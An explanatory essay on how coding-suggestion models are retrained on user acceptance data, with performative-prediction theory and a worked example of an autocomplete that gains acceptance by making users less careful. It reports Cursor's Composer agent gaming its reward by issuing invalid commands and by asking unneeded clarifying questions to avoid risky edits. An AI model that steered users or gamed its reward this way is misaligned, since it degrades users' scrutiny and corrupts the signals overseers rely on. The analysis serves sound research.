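# Hidden incentives for a suggestion model to make users more accepting

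## How suggestion models are trained on what users accept

A suggestion model is a machine-learning model that proposes text or code, which the user can accept, ignore or edit. Suggestion models produce the gray words that appear ahead of the cursor in Gmail and the lines of code that the programming assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor offer developers as they work. The user presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it.

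Each of those small decisions leaves a record, and some companies train the next version of the model on these records. They also watch the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept, and tend to treat a rise as progress. But the rate can rise either because the model has become better at guessing what people want or because it has made people more willing to accept suggestions they would once have rejected. Whether training ever rewards the second depends on the details of the training process, starting with how keystrokes become training data.

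### The retraining loop

When a developer pauses, the editor sends the model the code around the cursor, sometimes with snippets from related files. The model may return a suggestion, and the editor logs whether the developer accepts it. Engineers train a new version of the model on these logs and release it. The editor then logs how developers respond to that version's suggestions, so each version's suggestions help determine what the next one learns from.

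*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists only four items in a Copilot log entry: the time, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt sent to the model, and the suggestion it returned. The paper's sample covers two weeks of work by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw nearly 169,000 suggestions and accepted about one in five.

The software infers a rejection from what the user does next, because users don't press a "reject" button, and the rule can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source copy of Cursor's training loop in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. A developer who spends those ten seconds reading documentation is therefore logged as having rejected the suggestion.

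Acceptances are also ambiguous, because people often accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. Parth Thakkar took apart the Copilot extension for *Copilot Internals* (2022) and found that it checked whether accepted text was still in the file after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and two, five and ten minutes. The text counted as still there if the word-level changes came to less than half its length.

### Cursor Tab

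The fullest public account of a training loop in use is *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025). It explains how Cursor retrains its suggestion model, Tab, throughout the day on what users accept and reject. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries outputs and learns from the scores they receive. Tab runs on every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data for training.

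Four terms from reinforcement learning matter for everything that follows. The first is the *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the policy is the Tab model itself, and its actions are all the suggestions it could make, plus showing nothing. The *reward* is a number that the engineers attach to each action once they know how it turned out. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which lets the model behave somewhat randomly, looks at which actions earned high or low rewards, and shifts the probabilities accordingly. In symbols, the direction in which to move the model's weights θ is

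∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. Each logged case pushes the weights toward making its action more likely, in proportion to the reward, and a negative reward pushes the other way. (The states come in as users supply them, which limits what the update can register of the model's own effect on those users.)

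The E stands for an average over actions that the current policy takes, so the formula calls for *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the same model version that is being updated. Once the weights change, earlier data comes from a slightly different model, and the formula no longer strictly applies to it. Cursor therefore releases new checkpoints (saved versions of the model) quickly. Jackson and his coauthors put the time to release one and collect its data at 1.5 to 2 hours, which at Tab's volume is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per round. They call the approach unusual, since most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers and release a new model every few months.

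The last term is the *horizon*, which is how far into the future rewards are credited to an action. A chess program may credit an opening move with a win forty moves later. A suggestion model could in principle credit a suggestion with everything the user accepts for the rest of the day or year. In Cursor's published example, the horizon ends with the suggestion itself.

That example works like this. Suppose the engineers want Tab to speak up only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. They give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when nothing appears. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

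0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40 percent chance of acceptance, showing it earns 0.15 on average. If the chance is 10 percent, showing it loses 0.15 on average. Showing nothing always earns 0, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Designers can set a different threshold by changing the rewards. If an acceptance earns A and a rejection loses B, the break-even chance is B/(A + B). A policy trained to maximize this reward will end up behaving as if it estimated the chance of acceptance and applied the threshold, even if neither step is explicitly programmed.

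The reward Cursor uses in production is more complicated. It accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. Cursor has not published the formula.

The Tab model trained this way makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28 percent higher accept rate. If Tab had only left out suggestions that users would have refused, cutting the total by 21 percent, the accept rate would have risen by about 27 percent (1 divided by 0.79 is about 1.27). So nearly all of the improvement could have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions, with the number of accepted suggestions hardly changing. The figures don't prove that this happened, and the calculation assumes that the number of requests stayed the same, but it shows that the accept rate can rise this much without any change in the users.

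### Filters that predict acceptance

A simpler way to cut unwanted suggestions is to leave the suggestion model alone and put a second, much smaller model in front of it to predict whether the user will accept. Copilot had a filter of this kind. Thakkar found that it was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It used 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, the extension didn't send a request. GitHub has not made public what signal it trained the filter to predict. Cursor's engineers guess that it was acceptance, which seems likely.

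The filter gives a large weight to the feature about the previous suggestion. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the coefficients from a June 2022 version, including 0.997 for the previous label. If the label means what Thakkar takes it to mean, the filter estimates that the odds of a user accepting a suggestion are about 2.7 times as high if they accepted the last one, other things being equal. Even this small filter, then, relied on something about the user that carried over from one moment to the next.

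Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate filter and tested it retrospectively on their Microsoft logs. It could hide a quarter of the suggestions, and users had rejected about 95 percent of those. De Moor and colleagues tested four filters of their own in live use, comparing them with no filter in a small code-completion plugin over two weeks with 34 developers. The acceptance rate was 1.44 percent with the best filter and 1.42 percent with none, and the other three filters did worse than no filter. Their tool was different and had far fewer users, so this doesn't refute the Microsoft estimate, but it is a reason to be cautious about gains estimated from past logs.

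Cursor's method could influence users in more ways than a filter could, because it can change the suggestions themselves. A filter only chooses whether to show a suggestion that some other model writes. Cursor's method uses a policy gradient to retrain the suggestion model, which can alter anything about the text, including its length, its style, how bold it is, and which libraries it uses. If some way of writing suggestions happened to make people less choosy, the retrained model could learn to write that way, whereas a filter could exploit it only by letting more of those suggestions through.

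### Cursor under SpaceX, and the other assistants

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method from Tab to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report producing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. They also report two problems. Their pipeline discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The engineers caught both problems and changed the scoring. Neither problem involved changing users, but both show that a model trained on real users' responses can find ways to earn reward that its designers didn't have in mind.

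SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). At the end of November, the product became Grok Build (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The company says the editor keeps working as before (Faisal 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*), but it does not appear to have said whether Tab still retrains on users' choices every couple of hours.

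In March 2026 GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train its models on interaction data from individual Copilot users, including outputs they accepted or modified, unless they opted out. Business and enterprise customers were exempt. GitHub added that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. These statements don't show that acceptance serves as a reward for GitHub's models, as it does for Tab.

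In November 2025, GitHub described how it trains the Copilot model that predicts a developer's next edit. It uses reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. GitHub considers user acceptance later, when it decides what to ship. It gives promising candidates a small share of live traffic and compares them with the current model on acceptance, how often users hide suggestions, and speed. Over the summer of 2025, it tried nearly thirty candidates and rejected them all before one passed. That candidate showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions and had a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate. This is much the same pattern as Cursor's, although acceptance was never this model's training reward.

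RLinf's developers also used a language model as the judge when they tested their copy of the Cursor loop, because they didn't have enough real users. Such a judge can't be used to study influence on people, because its standards stay the same however many suggestions it evaluates.

Companies have already learned that acceptance is a poor sole target because it favors short suggestions, a problem that has nothing to do with changing users. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance, took 164 Python problems with known solutions, and checked how much of each correct solution to show for the highest predicted acceptance. Once the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring suggestion for more than 60 of the problems came from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was just the first token, a word or part of one. The first word of an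 answer is more likely to be right than the whole answer, so a model can get more acceptances by offering less.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) acknowledges that the company optimized the original Copilot for acceptance rate and later realized this could favor short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. Windsurf, another coding assistant, has made a similar change. According to daily.dev's *Windsurf Tab v2*, its second Tab model was trained with reinforcement learning to predict more code per suggestion while keeping its acceptance rate steady.

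### What a higher acceptance rate leaves open

Anyone with the logs can check how many suggestions users received and how long they were, so withholding or shortening suggestions is much easier to detect than a change in the users.

Mozannar and colleagues write the chance of acceptance as P(accept | X, S, φ), where X is the code, S is the suggestion, and φ is the programmer's state at that moment. The log contains X and S but not φ, so it lacks much of the information that helps predict acceptance. In one of their studies, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing as one of twelve states. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62 percent of the time without these labels and 84 percent of the time with them.

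Much of φ lasts only seconds, such as whether the programmer is looking at the suggestion. Other factors that affect acceptance persist from one suggestion to the next, such as the user's taste and habits, how much they trust the tool, and how closely they check its suggestions. These lasting traits make up the *user disposition*, which the log doesn't record either.

In Cursor's example, where the expected reward is p − 0.25, raising p from 30 to 40 percent triples the expected reward, from 0.05 to 0.15. This happens whether the suggestions have improved or the developer has merely stopped reading them carefully. Counting the characters that stay in the file may not separate the two cases either, because a developer who has stopped checking will probably leave the code where it is. So when a new version has a higher acceptance rate, its makers can't tell from that number alone whether the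 suggestions got better or the users got easier to please.

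## Two targets for retraining: the stable model and the optimal model

Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, uses separate terms in an equation for fitting users better and for changing them. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear take it and fill it up.

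The theory describes two models that retraining might aim for. The stable model scores best on the users it has produced, so retraining doesn't change it. The optimal model scores best of all when each model's effect on users is counted. The two models can be nearly identical, but only a search for the optimal model rewards changing users.

### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the framework. Ordinary learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. For a suggestion model, a data point z might be a stretch of code together with what the user did when a suggestion appeared there. If the company deploys a different model, some users will behave differently, and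 the data will change.

A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point. For a filter that predicts acceptance, the loss measures its prediction error. For a model that earns rewards for acceptances, the loss can be the negative of the reward. Most of the theory concerns accuracy, but Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power* that the theory's central distinction applies to other objectives too.

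The *performative risk* is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The weights θ appear twice here, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. The *decoupled risk* pulls these two roles apart:

R(θ′, θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ′)

The decoupled risk R(θ′, θ) is the loss of model θ on data that came from deploying model θ′. If θ′ is last month's release and θ is a candidate to replace it, R(θ′, θ) is the candidate's loss on data from last month's users. When the two models are the same, the decoupled risk equals the performative risk.

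A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that θₛ produces:

θₛ = the θ that minimizes R(θₛ, θ)

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θₒ = the θ that minimizes R(θ, θ)

A model is stable if no other candidate has a lower risk on the users as that model has shaped them. The optimal model is the one with the lowest risk when each candidate is evaluated on the users as they would become if that candidate were deployed. Its risk is therefore never higher than a stable model's, and it can be much lower.

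### Where retraining settles

The usual response to shifting data is to collect fresh data and retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version *repeated risk minimization*. In each round, the developer finds the best model for the data that the current model produces, then deploys the new model.

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes R(θₜ, θ)

If this process stops moving, the model it has reached is stable by definition. Whether it stops depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can move when the weights change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward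 as the weights change.

Now follow a change around the loop. Changing the weights by one unit moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, each correction is smaller than the last, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model. The condition is usually written

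ε < γ/β

They also show that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because predicting either value makes the other one correct.

Under similar assumptions, the stable and optimal models can't be far apart:

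distance between θₒ and θₛ ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data move. So if a model barely affects its users, it hardly matters which of the two a company aims for.

These theorems don't apply directly to a product like Cursor's Tab, because Tab is a neural network and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later work that needs weaker assumptions and measures sensitivity by the model's predictions rather than its weights. But as far as the published work shows, nobody has measured ε for a suggestion model in use, so the theorems are more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for predicting which will occur.

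The theorems also don't allow for a gap in suggestion logs, which contain no verdict on the suggestions that the model withheld. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this kind of gap, mainly in lending, and one of its examples carries over to suggestions. Suppose that users would accept every suggestion and that nine in ten are long. A filter has a single weight, which can't be negative. Raising it raises the score of short suggestions and lowers the score of long ones. With complete data, the best weight is zero, since long suggestions are so common. But any positive weight makes the filter hide the long suggestions, so the logs contain only short ones, and retraining then pushes the weight as high as it will go. Although the users haven't changed, the filter ends up hiding nine-tenths of the suggestions they would have accepted.

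### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two targets with a coin. Before each toss, the model receives a sign X, either +1 or −1. If nothing influences it, the coin comes up heads with probability 0.7 when X is +1 and 0.3 when X is −1, or 1/2 + μX with μ = 0.2. The model forecasts the probability of heads as 1/2 + θX, where the slope θ is its only weight.

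The forecast also affects the coin. The real chance of heads becomes

1/2 + μX + εθX

with ε = 0.1 in this version. If heads stands for acceptance, the rule describes users who accept a suggestion slightly more often when the software presents it as a likely match.

A model trained on data from before any model was in use learns a slope of 0.2. Using that model changes the real slope to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the model is slightly off. Retraining gives 0.22, which moves the real slope to 0.222, and each further round closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap. The process settles at the stable slope μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222, where the forecast exactly matches the coin's real probability.

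The optimal slope is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, but when that model is in use, the real slope is 0.225. When X is +1, the model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, while the real chance is 72.5 percent. The model with the lowest risk therefore misestimates the coin's odds, and retraining it on the data it produces would make it more accurate.

To see why it wins anyway, split its squared error into two pieces:

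risk = [ 1/4 − (real slope)² ] + (real slope − θ)²

The term in square brackets is the error that remains even when the forecast is exactly right, because tosses are random. It shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. The other term is the extra error from getting the slope wrong.

| Model | Forecast slope | Real slope | Error from randomness | Error from wrong slope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
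| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

The optimal model makes the coin more predictable by overstating, and it gains more from this than it loses by being wrong. The gain is tiny here, about 0.3 percent of the risk, but it grows quickly with the model's influence. If ε were 0.25, the optimal model would forecast 90 percent when the real chance was 80 percent.

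### The part of the gradient that retraining leaves out

The same trade-off appears in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Since θ enters the performative risk in two places, the gradient has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = ∂R/∂θ + ∂R/∂θ′, both taken at θ′ = θ

The term ∂R/∂θ measures how the loss changes when the model changes and the data stay fixed, so following it fits the model to the data. The term ∂R/∂θ′ measures how the loss changes when the data change and the model stays fixed, so following it moves the data toward something the model handles better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first mechanism *learning* and the second *steering*.

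For the coin, the fitting part is 2(θ − real slope) and the moving part is −2εθ. At the stable slope, the fitting part is zero because the forecast is right. The moving part is about −0.044, so raising the slope would lower the risk. At the optimal slope, the two parts are +0.05 and −0.05, and they cancel. Shifting the coin a little further would lower the risk by exactly as much as the extra inaccuracy would raise it.

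The moving part expresses the incentive to change users mathematically. If it is zero, a small push to users in any direction gains nothing. If it isn't zero, some change in users would improve the score, even if a given training method never finds it.

Plain retraining doesn't find the optimal model, because it follows only the fitting part of the gradient. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) treats this as a defect and presents an algorithm that estimates the missing part. AI safety researchers call this omission a *stop-gradient*, because the update treats a quantity as fixed even though the model affects it. In programming libraries such as PyTorch, a stop-gradient is a command that passes a number along unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Retraining on logs has the same effect without the command, because the new model can't change last week's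 keystrokes.

A single set of logs doesn't contain the information needed to put the moving part back in. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, by Du, Xie and Dong (2026), estimates that part directly by deploying a slightly altered model for each weight and recording how the population responds each time. This would be infeasible for a network with billions of weights. However, policy gradients and A/B tests can account for some or all of the moving part without calculating it separately, depending on the period over which they count rewards.

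### Forecasters who gain by being wrong

The coin is an example of a general problem with rewarding accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the log score used to train language models are both proper scoring rules. The guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome.

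Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They let f(p) be the true probability of an event once someone has published the forecast p. A forecast is true if p = f(p), that is, if p is a *fixed point* of f. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes honesty the only best answer when forecasts don't affect outcomes), there are cases where exactly one true forecast exists and a false one scores better. If f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both true and the best-scoring.

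In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes when there are only two outcomes, but no rule can do this for three or more.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example that shows how harmful the best-scoring forecast can be. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent risk without that care and a 20 percent risk with it. Any forecast above 70 percent triggers the care and lowers their risk to 20 percent, while any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent, so no forecast can be accurate. Retraining moves the forecast back and forth across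 the threshold. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70 percent, just low enough to withhold the care. Nine in ten of these patients then die, and the forecaster gets an average error of 0.13. Any forecast that triggered the care would have an average error above 0.4, since it would assign a high risk of death to patients who mostly survive.

Stop-gradients remove this incentive. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Treutlein and Hudson consider a forecaster that picks the best p for the current probabilities and ignores how p affects them. They prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the true ones. If repeated retraining converges, it converges to one of these. They prefer such forecasters on safety grounds because the forecasts are accurate and the training doesn't favor whichever true forecast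 scores best.

Where training started then determines which true forecast emerges. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts of a bank run influence whether readers withdraw their money. In their example, the true forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Their formula implies that repeated retraining leads to 10 percent from any starting point below 60 percent, and to 90 percent from any starting point above it. Both forecasts are accurate, but the bank probably fails if retraining leads to 90 percent.

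### Influence on this suggestion and on the next ones

D(θ) combines all of a model's effects on its data, fast or slow. Timing matters for suggestion models, so it helps to separate two kinds of influence.

*Same-step influence* is the effect of a suggestion on whether the user accepts that same suggestion. For example, a user may accept a completion with a confident comment above it but reject the same code without the comment. *Carry-over influence* is the effect of a suggestion on the user's disposition, which in turn affects whether they accept later suggestions. After accepting forty correct completions in a row, a developer may accept the forty-first without reading it.

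The coin has only same-step influence, since each forecast affects its own toss but not later ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *outcome performativity* for settings like this, in which a prediction affects the outcome but not the features of later cases.

The basic theory fits carry-over influence less well, because it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever users have experienced before. A model that slowly makes people less careful over six months breaks this assumption, because its users behave differently in June than in January. D(θ) can also be read as the data that would appear after users had fully adjusted, and some extensions in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey do something close to this, but a company that retrains every two hours never waits for users to finish adjusting.

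This distinction matters because a training method can block one kind of influence and allow the other. The horizon of Cursor's published reward ends with the suggestion, so the reward excludes the suggestion's effects on the user's later choices. It still includes any influence within the same step, so a policy gradient will reinforce a persuasive comment as readily as a good line of code.

### When the optimal model is the right goal

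Many researchers in this field would find it odd to treat the optimal model as a danger, because they are trying to find it. Izzo and colleagues argue that training should aim for low loss after deployment, and that a stable model can fall far short of this. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

Their proof uses a simple example. Deploying a model with weight θ always produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ between −10 and 10, the performative risk is −0.25θ². The best models are at the two ends, with a risk of −25. The only stable model is θ = 0, whose risk of 0 is the highest possible. Retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75 each time, so a company that began with one of the best models, θ = 10, would move to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and eventually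 toward the worst model at 0. The condition for convergence, ε < γ/β, holds. The upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models also holds, but it is too loose to be useful in this example.

If the loss includes everything that anyone cares about, this is a failure of retraining, and the remedy is to take the model's influence into account. Consider a navigation service whose loss is the total time that everyone in the city spends driving. The service should account for how its directions change traffic. Now suppose that the loss is instead the error in its forecasts of travel time. The optimal model might send drivers onto a road that is jammed every day, because a permanent jam is easy to forecast. The service has the same influence on traffic in both cases, but only the first loss covers what happens to the drivers.

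Kabra and Patel (2024) give a formula that shows where the gain can come from. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, they study a model that predicts a single number with squared error. If deploying the model shifts only the average of the data, the stable and optimal models coincide. If it also changes the spread, then the stable model's risk is higher than the optimal model's by a fraction

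σ²/(1 − μ)²

where σ is the model's effect on the spread and μ is now its effect on the average. The optimal model accepts some error in predicting the average in return for data that vary less. Kabra and Patel present this as a reason to fix retraining, and they derive a penalty term that brings it to the optimum. When the data are people's habits, though, less variation can mean that people have become more alike, and squared error counts that as an improvement.

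Hardt and colleagues observe that a video platform can raise its profits by better predicting what viewers like, or by steering viewers toward habits that are easier to predict and make money from, for example with addictive recommendations. They define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm, and prove that this power limits how much the firm can gain from steering. In their model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. A developer who can easily switch coding assistants is presumably harder to steer than one whose employer pays for only one assistant.

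Acceptance is an incomplete loss because it leaves out whether the code works, whether the developer understood it, and whether they would have accepted it after a careful look. Some ways of changing users to raise acceptance are harmless or even good. A developer may learn a library from the suggestions and then accept more of them because they can now tell which are correct. Another may accept more because they have stopped checking. Both changes improve the score through the same term of the gradient, so training on acceptance does not favor one over the other. The case for seeking the optimum is therefore weak for a model trained this way, even though Miller and colleagues are right about the mathematics.

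### A stable model may have changed its users

Aiming for stability isn't enough to avoid the problem, partly because a company may never reach a stable model. Retraining converges when the number εβ/γ from the retraining loop is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that when this number is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which has no known efficient method. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the weights. The paper also proves that any method that works by repeatedly refitting the model needs an exponential number of refits in the worst case. These are worst-case results, and a particular product may be much easier. But a company whose model strongly affects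 its users can't assume that retraining will eventually converge.

Even when retraining settles, the users may be quite different from before. The coin's real slope was 0.2 before the model existed, and under the stable model it is 0.222. Nothing in the training rewarded that change. It happened because the forecasts affected the coin and the retrained model adapted to the result. With a stronger effect, the same process could change users a lot, just as the newspaper's honest forecasts could lead its readers into a bank run.

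The company also couldn't tell from its own data that anything had happened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. Anyone with the current logs can test for stability by training a new model on them and checking whether it does better than the old one. But the logs come from people who have been using the current model, so they don't show what those people would have accepted after a year with a different one.

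## A worked example: an autocomplete that profits from less selective users

The example below uses made-up numbers and doesn't describe any product. Because it is invented, it can specify how users respond to every model, which a company can't learn from its logs. It tracks only the style of the suggestions and how readily users accept them, but that is enough to produce a model that raises its acceptance rate by giving users suggestions they originally liked less.

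### Style and readiness

The suggestion model chooses a style x between 0 and 1. Near 0 it offers a word or two at a time, and near 1 it offers long, finished blocks. Users have a readiness to accept, h, which is part of their disposition and so carries over from one suggestion to the next. The acceptance rate is

acceptance = h − 0.5(x − 0.3)²

Users like style 0.3 best. Acceptance falls as the style x moves away from 0.3 in either direction, slowly at first and then faster. It is 2 percentage points lower at style 0.5 than at 0.3, and 8 points lower at 0.7.

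Long exposure to a style also changes h. Suppose that people who receive longer completions get used to accepting whole blocks and gradually stop reading them line by line. After enough time with style x, their readiness settles at

H(x) = 0.25 + 0.2x

That comes to 0.31 for style 0.3 and 0.35 for style 0.5. The first equation describes same-step influence, and the second describes carry-over influence.

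### Giving up two points to gain four

Retraining on logs takes h as given, and the best style is 0.3 for any h. The model therefore settles at a style of 0.3, which makes it the performatively stable model. Readiness settles at 0.31, and users accept 31 percent of suggestions.

To find the performatively optimal model, replace h with the readiness that each style eventually produces:

long-run acceptance = 0.25 + 0.2x − 0.5(x − 0.3)²

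The slope of this curve is 0.2 − (x − 0.3), which is zero at x = 0.5. At that point, readiness is 35 percent and the style lowers acceptance by 2 points, so users accept 33 percent of suggestions.

The optimal model loses 2 points by using a style that people like less, and gains 4 because they have become less selective. If their readiness to accept suggestions had stayed at its original 31 percent, the new style would have a 29 percent acceptance rate forever. By users' original standards, the suggestions are worse, and the whole gain comes from the change in the users.

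Ordinary retraining would undo this. If a company deployed style 0.5 and waited for users to adjust, their readiness would be 35 percent. A model trained on the new logs would then return to style 0.3, which doesn't reduce acceptance. Acceptance would jump to 35 percent, then fall back to 31 as people resumed reading what they accept.

The fitting part of the gradient here is −(x − 0.3), and the moving part, which retraining leaves out, is 0.2. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses both parts and tests it on a simulated political party that picks its positions to please 1,000 voters, whose opinions shift in response. The party ends up with more agreement when it anticipates how it will move opinion than when it only adapts to the latest polls.

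*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves more broadly that no-regret learning methods lead to a form of stability, however users' behavior depends on past models. In the long run, these methods do about as well on the data they receive as any single fixed model would have done on the same data. Because the data is held fixed, the comparison ignores how each model would have changed the users. Style 0.3 passes this test, but style 0.5 fails it by 2 points, because it scores 33 percent and style 0.3 would have scored 35 percent on the same users.

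### How the horizon moves the best style

So far the example has skipped over the time that users take to change. Let readiness close a share λ = 0.1 of the remaining gap in each period:

next period's h = h + λ(H(x) − h)

If the model switches from style 0.3 to 0.5, acceptance first drops from 31 to 29 percent. It passes 31 percent seven periods later and reaches about 32.5 percent after twenty. Because of the early losses, the total number of acceptances doesn't exceed what it would have been without the switch until 17 periods have passed. A company that tried the new style for five periods would see only lower acceptance.

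Whether the switch is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight later acceptances get. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to the γ for curvature in the theory of retraining.) An acceptance one period from now counts γ times as much as one today, an acceptance two periods from now counts γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0 only the present counts, and the horizon lengthens as γ approaches 1.

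To find the best style for a given γ, suppose that the model raises x by a tiny amount, dx, for one period only. Acceptance in that period falls by

cost = (x − 0.3) · dx

In the next period, readiness is higher by 0.2λ · dx. Users then lose a share λ of this extra readiness in every period, so 0.2λ(1 − λ) · dx remains one period later, then 0.2λ(1 − λ)² · dx, and so on. Discounting each of these amounts and adding them up gives

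gain = 0.2γλ · [1 + γ(1 − λ) + γ²(1 − λ)² + …] · dx

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, which equals 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). At the best style, the cost of a small increase exactly matches the gain, so

best x = 0.3 + 0.2 · γλ / (1 − γ(1 − λ))

The current value of h doesn't appear in this formula, so the same style is best in every period, whatever state the users are in. The table gives results for λ = 0.1 and a model that previously used style 0.3.

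| Discount factor γ | Best style | Acceptance just after the switch | Acceptance once users have settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.395 | 30.6% | 32.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.482 | 29.4% | 33.0% |
| approaching 1 | 0.500 | 29.0% | 33.0% |

Changing the horizon is enough to move the target from the stable model to the optimal one, because the users and the reward for each acceptance are the same in every row.

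Whether a horizon is long depends on how fast users change. The best style is halfway between the two targets when γ = 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.91 here. Suppose instead that a period lasts two hours, roughly Cursor's release cycle, and that users need three months to close two-thirds of the gap. Then λ is about 0.001, and γ must be about 0.999 for the best style to be halfway. A model with a moderate horizon therefore has less incentive to cause slow changes in users, because the rewards come so late.

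### Published models of users with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced this kind of memory into the theory of performative prediction. In their version, the data depend on both the current model and the population's state in the previous round. One of their examples, geometric decay, mixes the population's response to the current model with its previous behavior in fixed shares. The rule for h updates a single number in the same way.

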